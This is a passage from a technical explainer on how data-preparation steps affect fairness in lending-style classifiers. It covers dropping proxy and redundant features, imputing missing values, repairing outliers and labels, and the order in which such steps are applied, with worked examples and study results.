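In linear models, the package puts a separate penalty on each proxy's coefficient, and in random forests it makes the trees less likely to split on a proxy.

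Researchers tried this on the incomes of people in mostly engineering jobs, with occupation as a proxy for gender. No single column had a correlation with gender above 0.14. They dropped gender and age and reduced the weight on occupation.

| Weight on occupation | Average error in predicted income | Correlation of prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $25,860 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | $26,240 | 0.095 |
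| 0.3 | $29,334 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | $28,443 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | $29,441 | 0.060 |

The correlation fell by about 40% and then levelled off, presumably because education and weeks worked also carry some information about gender. In another run, which kept age as a feature, the correlation fell from 0.063 to 0.040 and the error rose by less than 1%. The increase in error therefore depends heavily on which other features the model uses.

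**Scoring features.** Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, help analysts choose which features to keep. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For a set of features S, with group G and label L, they define

- accuracy = I(L; S | G and the other features), the information about the label that only S can supply, alone or in combination
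- discrimination = SI(L; S, G) × I(S; G) × I(S; G | L), where SI is the information about the label that S and the group share.

The discrimination measure is zero for a set of features S if S is unrelated to the label, unrelated to the group, or unrelated to the group among people with the same label. A single feature is scored by averaging how much it adds to every possible set of the other features (its Shapley value). Its final score is accuracy − α × discrimination, where the analyst chooses α. The results below are for 5,334 Black and white defendants in COMPAS and include the value of α at which each feature's score falls to zero.

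| Feature | Accuracy (× 100) | Discrimination (× 1,000,000) | α at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |

Prior offences are the most useful feature and the second most discriminatory, so a rule that deletes strong proxies would remove the best predictor. When the researchers retrained a classifier without one feature at a time, leaving out age or prior offences narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants' predictions the most, as the scores suggested. But α has no natural scale, because the discrimination measure is a product of three quantities. As α rises, charge degree is the first feature to reach zero, because it is nearly useless. It also has the lowest discrimination value, so dropping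 it does little for fairness.

The methods differ in what information about the group they leave in the data, and in whether the lender must ask new applicants which group they belong to.

| Method | Group needed for new applicants? | Group information left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | No | Everything the other features reveal |
| Delete proxies too | No | Whatever the remaining features reveal together |
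| Train with the attribute, then use a constant | No | Group differences in the other features |
| Subtract the linear part | Yes | Differences in spread, shape and combinations |
| Disparate impact remover, λ = 1 | Yes | Combinations of features |
| Down-weight proxies | No | All of it, with less influence for the chosen proxies |
| Select features by score | No | Whatever the selected features reveal together |

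After deleting or changing features, the lender can measure proxy strength on the new data by testing how well a classifier predicts group membership from it. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the group information is gone, because a more flexible classifier might find a pattern that the first one missed.

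## Removing redundant and mostly empty features

Analysts usually drop a column because it is nearly empty or seems to contain the same information as another column, reasons unrelated to protected attributes. Dropping it makes the model simpler and often more stable, because a regression can't easily separate the effects of two nearly identical features. But a column that doesn't improve predictions for most people can be the only useful one for a small group.

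### Redundancy and correlation

A feature F is redundant if it adds nothing to the prediction of the label L once one knows the remaining features R:

P(L | F, R) = P(L | R).

Statisticians call this conditional independence of L and F given R. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts redundant features with strongly relevant ones, which add information whatever other features the model already has. The strongly relevant features form the label's Markov blanket, a minimal set such that, once the model has it, no other feature adds information about the label.

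Common filters only compute the correlation between each pair of features and drop one of the pair if the correlation exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. They miss some redundant features. For example, a household's total income is redundant if the table lists the incomes of its five members, but if those incomes vary independently and by equal amounts, the total has a correlation of only 0.45 with each. These filters can also drop a feature that is highly correlated with another but not redundant, which is a more serious error.

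Redundancy also depends on which other features remain. If two columns are identical, an analyst can drop either one, but dropping both loses the information. A redundant feature can therefore become useful once another is removed. After Zhang and colleagues' method removes features that reveal the protected attribute, it looks for replacements among features that were previously redundant. On five datasets, it improved equalized odds by 52% on average over six other selection methods, with almost no change in accuracy.

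### The rent-history example

Suppose a lender predicts repayment for 1,000 applicants from credit history and rent history, each coded 1 for good and 0 for poor. For 900 applicants, the two always agree. The other 100, perhaps recent immigrants, have no credit history, and the software codes the blank as 0. In both groups, half the applicants have a good rent history, and rent history predicts repayment with 80% accuracy.

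Rent history is 1 for 500 people, and credit history is 1 for 450 of them. The correlation between the two features is therefore

(0.45 − 0.5 × 0.45) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55) = 0.90,

and a filter may drop either one.

| Features kept | Accuracy for the 900 | Accuracy for the 100 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rent history only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Credit history only | 80% | 50% | 77% |

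Without rent history, the model predicts default for everyone in the smaller group, although half of them repay. Their true positive rate falls from 80% to zero, so the equal opportunity difference rises from 0 to 80 points. An analyst who looks only at overall accuracy sees a drop of 3 points and may accept it in exchange for a simpler model. Giving blanks their own code wouldn't help, because no remaining feature distinguishes the people in the smaller group who repay from those who don't.

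Testing for conditional independence correctly identifies credit history as the redundant column. Once the lender knows people's rent history, their credit history doesn't help predict whether any of them will repay. Rent history does add information when the lender already knows credit history. Of the 550 people with a credit history of 0, the 50 with a good rent history repay 80% of the time and the other 500 repay 20% of the time. Correlation can't show which of the two columns to keep, because it is symmetrical.

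Some filters keep whichever feature correlates more strongly with the label. Here that is rent history, but only narrowly (0.60 against 0.54). If credit history were slightly more accurate for the 900, at 84%, it would correlate more strongly with repayment, and a filter with a slightly lower threshold would keep it instead of rent history. Credit history alone would then give an overall accuracy of 80.6%, against 80% for rent history alone, but accuracy for the 100 would still be 50%. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general weakness of filters that ignore protected attributes, because they select the slightly more accurate feature even if it leads to more discrimination.

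### Columns that are mostly empty

Now suppose the lender asks for rent history only from people without a credit history. The rent column is then 90% empty, so a rule like the one in the COVID-19 study, which dropped columns with at least half their values missing, would delete it. Accuracy would again be 77% overall and 50% for the 100 people without a credit history.

The column is complete for one group and empty for the other, but the overall share of missing values doesn't show this, so the lender should calculate the share for each group before dropping any column. It can also check, without knowing anyone's group, whether a sparse column is filled in where another is blank.

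The opposite pattern is probably more common. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, cite research showing that records from minority groups often have more missing values. A column may then be useful mainly for the majority. Dropping it can narrow the gap in accuracy, but only by making predictions worse for the majority, which helps nobody. (A blank can also act as a proxy, if one group's records are blank much more often.)

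### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide a group's error into three parts:

- Noise (N), as before, is the lowest error possible with the available features.
- Bias (B) is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, over many possible training samples, differs from the best one.
- Variance (V) is the error that arises because the model's predictions change from one training sample to another.

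The gap in error between groups a and b is then

|(Nₐ − N_b) + (Bₐ − B_b) + (Vₐ − V_b)|.

(For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms include correction factors, because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck.)

Removing a feature can't reduce the noise, because the best predictor could already ignore it. If the feature is redundant, the noise stays the same. In the rent-history example, the noise stays at 20% for the 900 but rises from 20% to 50% for the 100. That increase accounts for the whole 30-point gap in accuracy, and collecting more records with the same columns wouldn't reduce it.

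Removing features usually reduces variance, and small groups can benefit most. Suppose the lender fits a separate linear regression to each group, with p features and n records, to predict how much of a loan a person will repay. If the features are normally distributed, the expected squared error on new applicants is roughly the noise multiplied by

1 + p / (n − p − 1).

With 20 features, this factor is 1.03 for the 700 people in W but 2.05 for the 40 in Z. If 15 of the features are redundant, dropping them reduces Z's factor to 1.15 and barely changes W's. The benefit is smaller when all groups share one model, because that model is trained on everyone's records.

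The researchers tested their approach by training random forests on the Adult dataset without the sex column. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. By extrapolation, they estimated that unlimited records would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. These remaining gaps must come from noise or bias, since variance can't explain them.

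They then looked for jobs in which the gap was especially large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the women who earned more than $50,000 but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men who earned that much. One possible reason is that, in managerial jobs, the available features explain more of the variation in men's pay than in women's. If so, dividing these jobs into finer categories could narrow the gap, but this would add detail to the data instead of removing it.

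### The simplicity theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, ask whether a simplified model can ever offer the best combination of accuracy and fairness. They consider a lender who ranks applicants and approves a fixed share of them. Each applicant has a true value, such as their chance of repaying. "Efficiency" is the average value of the approved applicants, and "equity" is the share of them who belong to a disadvantaged group D rather than an advantaged group A. This measure of equity is close to demographic parity and does not account for error rates.

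A simplified rule sorts people into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the others, and everyone in it gets the cell's average value as their score. Dropping columns produces a rule of this kind, and so does a short decision tree. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. People with the same features have the same value, whichever group they belong to.
2. The higher the value of a combination of features, the higher the ratio of A to D among the people who have it.
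3. Different sets of people don't have exactly equal average values by coincidence.
4. The scores are true averages, with no error from small samples.

Under these assumptions, every simplified rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every approval rate, and both more efficient and more equitable at at least one rate.

Here is an example with 100 people in each group.

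| Features | Chance of repaying | People in A | People in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Steady job only | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| Savings only | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 30% | 10 | 40 |

The lender can make 50 loans. If a rule gives more than 50 people the same score, the lender chooses among them at random.

| Rule | Average chance of repaying | Share of loans to D |
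|---|---|---|
| Use both features | 90% | 20% |
| Drop savings | 80% | 30% |
| Drop savings, but first approve the 10 people in D who have both | 81% | 38% |
| Drop savings and use group membership | 81% | 0% |

The third rule is better than the second in both respects. The proof is similar and involves finding members of D with above-average values for their cell, or members of A with below-average values, and moving some of them to a different place in the ranking.

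The theorem is a weaker argument against dropping features than it may appear. The model with both features doesn't beat the simplified one on both efficiency and equity, since it cuts D's share of the loans from 30% to 20%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with an example of their own. The third rule also puts people from D ahead of people from A with identical features. In this example, the two percentages add up to 110% for every rule that ignores group membership, so a lender that can't use group membership can't improve on the simplified rule in either efficiency or equity without doing worse on the other.

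Their second theorem applies more directly to a lender that drops columns. Under the same assumptions, adding group membership to any simplified rule that ignores it raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the lending example, group membership adds nothing when the model has both features. If the lender drops the savings feature, people with steady jobs have an average chance of repaying of 81% in A and 77% in D, because fewer of those in D have savings. A lender that cares only about repayment then has a reason to use group membership or a proxy for it, and if it does, all 50 loans go to A.

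They give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays can no longer show their skill, and the college has a new reason to count their background against them. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

The second assumption is demanding because D's share must fall with every increase in value, and a lower average value in D doesn't guarantee that. In the paper's counterexample, D has a lower average value overall, but once one feature is removed, members of D have a higher average value than members of A with the same remaining feature, so using group membership helps D. Whether the results extend to linear models, which many lenders use, is also an open question.

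### Experiments with larger and smaller feature sets

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that a larger feature set improved fairness by 38% on average and raised accuracy. More training records did not improve fairness, and made it worse when there were too few features. This fits the argument about noise, since extra records can't replace missing information.

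Galhotra and colleagues found the opposite for fairness. In their experiments on medical spending, German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, the classifier with all the features was the most accurate but had the largest gaps in error rates. Their method starts with a list of "admissible" features, through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome, such as the type of loan a person chooses. It then uses conditional independence tests to add features that either carry no information about the protected attribute or carry some without making the predictions less fair. The resulting classifiers had much smaller gaps and lost little accuracy. Classifiers that used only the admissible features were also fair but considerably less accurate.

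The two results are compatible if which features a model has matters more than how many. A feature can reduce noise for a poorly measured group, bring in information about the protected attribute, or do both. Running many statistical tests to select features also produces many false alarms. In simulated data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, testing one feature at a time wrongly rejected about 47 harmless features. Testing in batches reduced this to fewer than five.

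Analysts more often use filters that ignore the protected attribute. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, offers three that score each feature separately by its association with the label, so they don't detect redundancy. SelectKBest keeps the K highest-scoring features, SelectPercentile keeps the top 10% by default, and SelectFpr keeps every feature that passes a significance test. Biswas and Rajan found that the first two often increased unfairness, while SelectFpr had little effect because it removes fewer features.

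Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether such findings hold when a dataset changes slightly. They inferred a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, from each of six datasets. The data often don't show which way an arrow should point, such as the one between gender and occupation in Adult, so several graphs fit equally well. The researchers generated synthetic datasets from these graphs and searched for pairs of similar datasets on which a filter had very different effects.

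The table shows how two filters changed the equal opportunity difference, in percentage points, for five of the datasets. Positive numbers mean a wider gap. The results on synthetic data are for logistic regression.

| Dataset | SelectKBest, original data | SelectKBest, synthetic pair | SelectFpr, original data | SelectFpr, synthetic pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | −8 and +23 | 0 | −1 and +10 |
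| COMPAS | +5 | −4 and +6 | +4 | −3 and +5 |
| Law School | +2 | −3 and +5 | +2 | 0 and 0 |
| Student | −2 | −2 and +1 | 0 | −2 and +3 |
| Heart Disease | +4 | −14 and +10 | 0 | −14 and +10 |

The two graphs behind the SelectKBest results for Adult differ only in the direction of one arrow. SelectPercentile had even larger effects, from −44 to +29 points on Adult, probably because keeping 10% of Adult's ten features leaves only one.

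The researchers argue that the original datasets make filters look more reliable than they are. But they searched for extreme cases, so the synthetic results don't show what usually happens. The effects were also much smaller with other models. SelectKBest never changed the gap by more than 6 points with decision trees or support vector machines. Still, the experiments show that a lender can't assume a filter will have the same effect on its own data as on Adult.

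### The case for fewer features

A shorter list of features has advantages besides lower variance. The lender has less data to buy, store and protect, and applicants answer fewer questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that simple models may be easier to audit and may allow more people to take part in building them. With five features, an auditor can examine how each one affects each group, which is much harder with 500.

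Some researchers also restrict the features to improve fairness. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) combines a model that uses all the features with a simpler one. For the simpler model, the method looks for the smallest set of non-sensitive features that meets a fairness condition, and it considers predictive performance when several sets of that size qualify. It checks the condition on the training data, so the fairness gaps may be wider for people outside that data. Restricting features in this way doesn't contradict the simplicity theorem, which guarantees that a better rule exists but not that a developer can find it or is free to use it.

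To decide whether to drop a column, the lender can train the model with and without it and compare each group's errors on records held out of training. With 100 test records from the smaller group, this would easily detect the effect of dropping rent history, which cuts accuracy from 80% to 50%. Smaller drops in accuracy are harder to detect, especially in a group as small as Z. An inconclusive test is a reason to keep the column if the lender already collects it and has no privacy reason to delete it.

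## Correcting missing values, outliers, inconsistent codes and labels

An analyst who finds errors in a column can correct the entries instead of dropping the column. The analyst must then decide which entries are wrong and what to replace them with. Software usually does both by comparing each record with the rest of the data, most of which come from the majority group.

### Missing values

Missing values recorded as a code are harder to detect than empty cells. In German Credit, for example, one savings code means "unknown / no savings account", as the code table in *SAFES* (2024) shows.

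Statisticians distinguish three patterns:

- Missing completely at random: the gaps are unrelated to anything about the person, as when a clerk accidentally skips a line.
- Missing at random: the gaps depend only on information that the table contains, as when younger applicants skip the income question more often and the table includes age.
- Missing not at random: the gaps depend on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself, as when people with low incomes leave the field blank.

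Analysts usually handle missing values by deleting incomplete rows or by imputation, which means filling each gap with an estimate such as the column's average. Suppose group W has 700 people and group X has 200, and 10% of W and 30% of X left their income blank. If the recorded incomes average 40,000 in W and 30,000 in X, the average of all 770 is about 38,200, and the analyst enters that figure for 70 people in W and 60 in X. If the people who left the field blank earn as much on average as the rest of their group, the figure is about 1,800 too low for W and 8,200 too high for X.

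The 60 people in X whose incomes were missing now all have the same income, so a model can't use income to distinguish those who could afford the loan from those who couldn't. This information is lost for 30% of X but only 10% of W, so the change may help X less than it appears to. Deleting incomplete rows would remove the same people from the training data. A third option is a placeholder such as "missing", which lets the model learn a separate effect for blanks.

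Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, argued against deleting rows with missing values. They measured the percentage-point gap between groups in the share of favourable labels, separately for complete and incomplete rows.

| Dataset and attribute | Incomplete rows | Complete rows | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 3.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Adult, sex | 11.2 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
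| COMPAS, race | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Titanic passengers, class | 27.2 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Titanic passengers, sex | 47.3 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

They call the incomplete rows "fairer" and ask why everyone throws them away. The pattern is consistent, but deleting these rows changed the overall gap by less than 1 point in every case. In Adult, the gap in the incomplete rows may also be small because few of the people in them earn over $50,000, which leaves little room for a difference. Most of the missing values are in the columns for occupation and type of employer, and people without a recorded occupation presumably seldom earn that much.

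A standard test rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random in all three datasets, so the complete rows are not a random sample of the people in the data. Toolkits that delete incomplete rows therefore train and test models on an unrepresentative sample.

### Outliers

An outlier is a value far from the others. It may be a typing error or a correct record of an unusual person, and the value alone often doesn't show which. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, tested three common detection rules:

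- The standard deviation rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
- The interquartile rule takes the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles and flags values more than 1.5 times that distance below the 25th or above the 75th.
- An isolation forest looks at whole rows and flags those that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. The researchers set it to expect 1% of rows to be outliers.

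The usual repair replaces a flagged value with the column's mean, median or mode.

Suppose the middle half of the lender's applicants have between 12 and 16 years of credit history, with a median of 14. The interquartile rule then treats anything from 6 to 22 years as normal. If the people in Z are mostly young and have histories of two to five years, the rule flags all 40 of them, and the repair changes each history to 14 years. Z makes up only 4% of the data, so its members hardly affect the quartiles that set the normal range.

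On a bell curve, the interquartile rule flags 0.7% of values and the standard deviation rule flags 0.3%. On skewed data, the two percentages can differ much more. The standard deviation rule can flag at most one value in nine, while the interquartile rule can flag nearly half.

### Inconsistent codes

Two codes, such as "M" and "male", may mean the same thing, or the documentation may give a code the wrong meaning. Analysts can find some of these errors with consistency rules, such as one that flags jobs with a start date before the worker's birth. But the rules can be biased. A rule that requires a married man's spouse to be a woman would treat accurate records of same-sex couples as errors and change them.

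Checking each value against the code table would not catch the errors in the German Credit dataset, because the table allows every value. Someone has to notice that the totals are implausible. For example, according to the original documentation, more than 96% of the borrowers, all customers of a bank in southern Germany, were foreign workers. Fabris and colleagues report that the code for foreign workers is reversed.

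The more damaging error is in a column that combines sex and marital status. The original code table wrongly assigns each code to one sex. In the corrected version of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this column.

Many papers extract sex from the column anyway. The AIF360 toolkit converts each value in the column to "male" or "female", so researchers who load the dataset with it get a separate column for sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) also splits the column in two, although the correction was already public.

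Correcting the codes has different effects on different published results:

- **Sex.** The results no longer describe men and women, and reanalysis can't repair them. As with guessed race, putting people in the wrong group tends to shrink the measured gap. Nobody knows how many borrowers are misclassified, so nobody can work out the true gap.
- **Foreign workers.** A reported gap keeps its size, but the groups swap places. If a paper found that a method helped foreign workers, the method actually helped German borrowers.
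- **Age and overall accuracy.** These results hardly change, because a training algorithm usually treats a category the same way whatever its name is.

### Wrong labels

Label-correction software, such as the cleanlab library, trains a classifier on the data and flags records whose labels conflict with its high-confidence predictions. A common repair is to flip those labels. This works if mistakes are scattered among otherwise similar records, but it assumes that any label that breaks the pattern is wrong.

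The rent-history example from the previous section shows how label correction can go wrong. Suppose the lender has dropped rent history, leaving credit history as the only feature, and all 1,000 repayment labels are correct. The 100 people without a credit history have the same code as people with a poor one. Only about 25% of people with that code repaid, compared with 80% of people with a good history. A label corrector will therefore tend to flag people with that code who repaid and people with a good history who defaulted.

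| Applicants | Repaid, true labels | Labels flipped | Repaid, "corrected" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with a credit history | 450 | 90 to "defaulted", 90 to "repaid" | 450 |
| 100 without one | 50 | 50 to "defaulted" | 0 |

All 230 flips are mistakes. They cancel out in the large group but lower the small group's base rate from 50% to zero. The data also look cleaner, because credit history now predicts every label.

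### The largest study of automatic cleaning

Guha and colleagues measured how these repairs affect fairness on five datasets: Adult, Californian income records from Folktables, German Credit, 150,000 credit records with age as the protected attribute, and 70,000 patient records labelled for heart disease.

For each combination of dataset, error type, repair and model, the researchers sampled up to 15,000 records, split them into training and test sets, and trained one model on repaired data and one on unrepaired data. The models were logistic regression, nearest neighbours and XGBoost. The researchers repeated this to get 100 results per combination, then tested whether the difference between training on repaired and unrepaired data was statistically significant. The study includes 26,400 model evaluations.

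Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons between groups defined by one attribute. Outliers showed no clear pattern, and the label corrector usually flagged a larger share of the advantaged group. Some rules flagged up to 51% of a group's records, which suggests many false alarms.

Missing values are certain to be real gaps in the records, but nobody knows how many outlier and label flags are correct, or how many errors the detectors missed. The researchers suspect that detectors mainly find the kinds of error that affect the majority.

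The table shows how often a repair significantly narrowed or widened the gap between groups. The remaining cases showed no significant change. The intersectional comparisons compare a group advantaged in two ways with a group disadvantaged in both, such as white men with Black women, and exclude everyone else.

| Error repaired | Fairness measure | One attribute: improved | One attribute: worsened | Intersectional: improved | Intersectional: worsened |
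|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Equal opportunity | 14.8% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Missing values | Predictive parity | 30.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Outliers | Equal opportunity | 3.7% | 48.7% | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| Outliers | Predictive parity | 14.8% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 16.7% |
| Labels | Equal opportunity | 81.0% | 4.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels | Predictive parity | 33.3% | 47.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

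Imputing missing values worsened demographic parity more often than it improved it (36.1% of cases against 24.1% for single attributes, and 38.9% against 22.2% for intersectional groups). Repairing labels worsened demographic parity in over 75% of cases.

The results are clearest for outliers. Replacing them lowered accuracy in nearly half the cases and seldom helped fairness. The interquartile rule did the most harm, widening a fairness gap in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the standard deviation rule.

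Compared with deleting incomplete rows from the training data, imputing missing values rarely reduced accuracy (13% of cases) and often raised it (43.5%), but it widened the gap in true positive rates more than twice as often as it narrowed it. So keeping incomplete rows, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues advocate, doesn't guarantee a fairer model. When imputation did help, a placeholder was usually the best choice for categorical columns, improving fairness in 35 cases, against 18 for other methods. In the Californian data, a blank occupation often means that the question didn't apply, for example because the person is under 18, and a placeholder keeps that information.

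### Why repairing labels moved two measures in opposite directions

Guha and colleagues' explanation is that models trained on repaired labels approve more people. This includes more people who deserve approval in the disadvantaged group, but also more who don't deserve it in the advantaged group.

Here is how that could look for W and X. The numbers are invented.

| | W before | X before | W after | X after |
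|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 336 of 420 | 48 of 80 | 378 of 420 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong approvals | 84 of 280 | 12 of 120 | 126 of 280 | 12 of 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Share approved | 60% | 30% | 72% | 40% |

The equal opportunity difference falls from 20 points to 5, because X had more wrongly rejected applicants to recover. The predictive parity difference rises from zero to 10 points, because W's extra approvals include 42 mistakes and X's include none. The demographic parity difference rises from 30 points to 32. The study usually found that the three measures moved in these directions.

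The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, Guha and colleagues gave nearly the opposite explanation to the one they later published. They wrote that the repaired model becomes more conservative and gives the disadvantaged group fewer favourable predictions.

The label results also rest on few cases, 21 for single attributes and 12 for intersectional groups. Three of the 12 come from German Credit, where the researchers dropped the foreign-worker column as unreliable but still took sex from the combined column. The score of 100% for equal opportunity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages also give only the frequency of significant changes, so a repair that often widens a gap may widen it only slightly.

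Comparing several repairs can help an analyst find one that doesn't worsen fairness. In the study, 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure had at least one such repair, and 30 had one that improved fairness. Only 17 had one that improved both fairness and accuracy. A repair chosen because it scored best will look better than it is, so the analyst should test it on records that weren't used to choose it.

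### Random and biased label errors

The harm label errors do depends heavily on whether they are random. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) added errors to 15 tabular datasets and tested 22 kinds of model.

Random label errors only slightly reduced the accuracy of the better models. With 30% to 40% of labels flipped, the average accuracy of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6%, while a support vector machine lost about 5 points. The effect on fairness was less predictable. On data about US colleges, random errors in 30% of labels nearly doubled the support vector machine's equalized odds difference between veterans and non-veterans, from 6.5 to 12.4 points, even though the errors were unrelated to veteran status.

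To create biased errors, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in one subgroup, mostly in one direction. In the data on high blood pressure, for example, they changed only positive diagnoses of people in poverty. These biased errors affected about 7% of all labels on average but widened the gap in true positive rates by a reported mean of 22 points.

Errors aimed at one group hurt that group, often without a noticeable drop in overall performance. On a dataset for predicting unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97% while the gap in true positive rates reached 79 percentage points for logistic regression. Only about one person in 30 in those data belongs to the positive class, so a model can miss nearly all of them in one group without losing much accuracy. Methods designed for fairness were vulnerable too, even though their inputs identified which feature the errors depended on. For one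 of these methods, the equalized odds measure rose by over 300%.

Biased errors are also harder to correct automatically. A label corrector finds a random error because it is inconsistent with the records around it. Biased errors are consistent with one another, so the corrector may learn them as the pattern and flip the remaining correct labels. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup by hand.

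### Cleaning in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their records. Each client, such as a bank, trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which combines them. Nobody sees the full data, so each client must either clean its records using its own averages or join a protocol that computes shared averages.

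In *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness*, Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak ran 2,365 training workloads with 21 cleaning methods, three models and five datasets, two on income (including Adult) and three on health. Cleaning improved the demographic parity difference in 53% of cases and worsened it in 41%. It improved the equal opportunity difference in 43% of cases and worsened it in 47%. Accuracy rose in 40% of cases and fell in 49%.

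The table shows results for some of the methods. "Performance" covers accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score, and "fairness" covers five measures of gaps between groups.

| Cleaning method | Performance improved | Performance worsened | Fairness improved | Fairness worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values: each client's own mean | 42% | 58% | 53% | 38% |
| Missing values: mean across clients | 42% | 58% | 53% | 45% |
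| Outliers: interquartile rule, mean across clients | 22% | 65% | 27% | 66% |
| Outliers: standard deviation rule, mean across clients | 27% | 45% | 38% | 48% |
| Labels: cleanlab, flipped | 97% | 0% | 43% | 49% |
| Labels: FedCorr, flipped | 28% | 72% | 60% | 39% |

FedCorr, a label corrector designed for federated learning, assumes that some clients have clean data and others have most of the errors. The researchers think this assumption didn't hold here, which would explain FedCorr's poor performance.

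Cleanlab almost always improved performance, but fairness was as likely to get worse as better. With random label errors added to the Adult dataset, cleaning kept precision and fairness stable up to an error rate of about 20%. Above that rate, both deteriorated sharply, mainly because Cleanlab no longer had enough correct labels to learn from.

The federated study and Guha and colleagues' study both found that replacing outliers identified by the interquartile rule tends to harm fairness. Their results differ on imputing missing values, which more often improved fairness in the federated study. Only two of that study's datasets, both on income, had missing values, so its evidence on imputation is thin.

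In the federated study, only 6% to 10% of results for the fairness measures were statistically insignificant, compared with about half for missing values and outliers in the other study. This may be partly because its 100 measurements per test came from 20 consecutive rounds in each of five training runs. A model changes little from one round to the next, so these measurements are far from independent, and chance differences between runs will tend to appear statistically significant.

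### Are better data fairer data?

The evidence is against the claim that better data are fairer data, if "better" means that the data pass automatic checks. Across Guha and colleagues' three types of model, cleaning worsened fairness in 25% to 32% of cases and improved it in 14% to 16%, and the federated results are split roughly evenly. A dataset score that rises as missing values and outliers are removed would also rise after many of the repairs that widened gaps between groups.

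They may instead mean that the data contain fewer actual mistakes. Neither cleaning study tests this, because nobody knows which records in these datasets are wrong. The experiments with biased errors support the claim for one important case, in which labels are wrong mostly for one group. Correcting those labels should remove much of the resulting gap.

But perfect correction can also widen a gap. Suppose a share e of the labels in every group is wrong at random. A group with a true base rate of r will then have a recorded rate of

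r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r,

so any gap between two groups shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. If 10% of the lender's labels were wrong in this way, the recorded rates of 60% in W and 40% in X would correspond to true rates of 62.5% and 37.5%. Correcting every mistake would widen the gap from 20 points to 25, and a classifier that reproduced the labels would do worse on demographic parity. That is no reason to keep the mistakes. It means that the effect of correct data on fairness depends on what the mistakes were hiding.

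Unlike researchers who work with anonymised records, the lender can check a suspicious value against the original application. Before accepting any automatic repair, it can count how many records the software flags in each group and check a random sample by hand. The sample should include records that weren't flagged, because the software may miss the kinds of error that are common in small groups. Z has only 40 applicants, so the lender could check all of them.

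## How the steps interact, and why their order matters

Analysts rarely take just one preparation step. Each step works on the output of earlier steps, so swapping two steps can change the result.

Suppose the lender wants to merge Y and Z into "Other" and also reweight the records so that every group has the same approval rate. If it merges first, "Other" has 50 approved and 50 refused applicants, and the formula gives each approved applicant a weight of 1.1 and each refused applicant a weight of 0.9. If it reweights first, people in Y and Z keep the weights calculated for their own groups.

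| Weighted approval rate | Merge, then reweight | Reweight, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| W | 55% | 55% |
| X | 55% | 55% |
| Other | 55% | 55% |
| Y, within Other | 74.0% | 55% |
| Z, within Other | 23.4% | 55% |

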